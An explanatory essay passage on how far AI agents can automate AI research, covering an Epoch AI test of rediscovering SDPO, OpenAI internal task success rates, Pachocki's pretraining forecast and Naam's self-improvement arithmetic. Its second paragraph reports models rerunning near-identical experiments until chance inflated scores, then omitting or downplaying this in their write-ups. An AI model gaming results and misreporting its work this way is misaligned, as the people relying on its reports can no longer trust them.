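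In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested a narrower question, whether AI could discover an improvement to RL that human researchers had already found. The improvement was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

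On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. The method also seems to have borrowed from ones Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A company using such agents would have to check every claim, which would cancel some of the benefit of automation.

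The models had difficulty putting a known idea into practice, as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. SDPO is also closer to an engineering gain than to a new paradigm, so the models failed at what should be the easier task.

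Public tests may understate what the companies' own researchers can do with AI. Anthropic limits Fable 5's performance on frontier AI research, according to R&D World, and both companies have stronger internal models. Progress has also been quick. Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on their test than models would have done a year earlier.

AI does best where it can try many variations and measure each one. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled published ones.

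The pattern is similar inside OpenAI. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. By type of task, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 29% for building environments to train and test models, a large part of the work in RL. Researchers there said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining researchers had developed parts of the design with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

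That difference fits Pachocki's expectation that AI's largest contribution may come in pretraining. In his essay for OpenAI, he wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. He based this on mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a better base model, solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks the same could happen in deep learning, where researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

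Pachocki partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison by noting that deep learning relies more on experiments. A mathematician can often check a proof without new data, but testing an idea about pretraining takes computing time, and a small test may give the wrong answer. Pretraining loss does provide a precise score for each experiment, though, and agents work best when they have one. If Pachocki is right, AI progress could speed up in 2027 even if RL has stalled.

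Ramez Naam doubts that such gains would sustain themselves. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement also takes more research than the last. If one improvement made research 10% more productive, but the next improvement of the same size took 60% more work, the second would take about 45% longer (1.6/1.1) with the same staff and computers. Offsetting the extra work would take five such 10% gains, so this loop would be five times too weak.

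Part of Naam's case was that AI progress showed no sign of running away. METR's estimate for Anthropic, published after he wrote, weakens that part, but a company can speed up for a while even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, particularly if it keeps adding compute. Naam also said that he could be wrong, as other forecasters who underestimated AI had been.

AI assistance could also make up for a slowdown in RL without runaway acceleration. In the example where the limit on RL compute cut growth from 15 to 8.6 ECI points a year, AI would have to speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7 to restore the original pace. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of that size to AI at Anthropic today.
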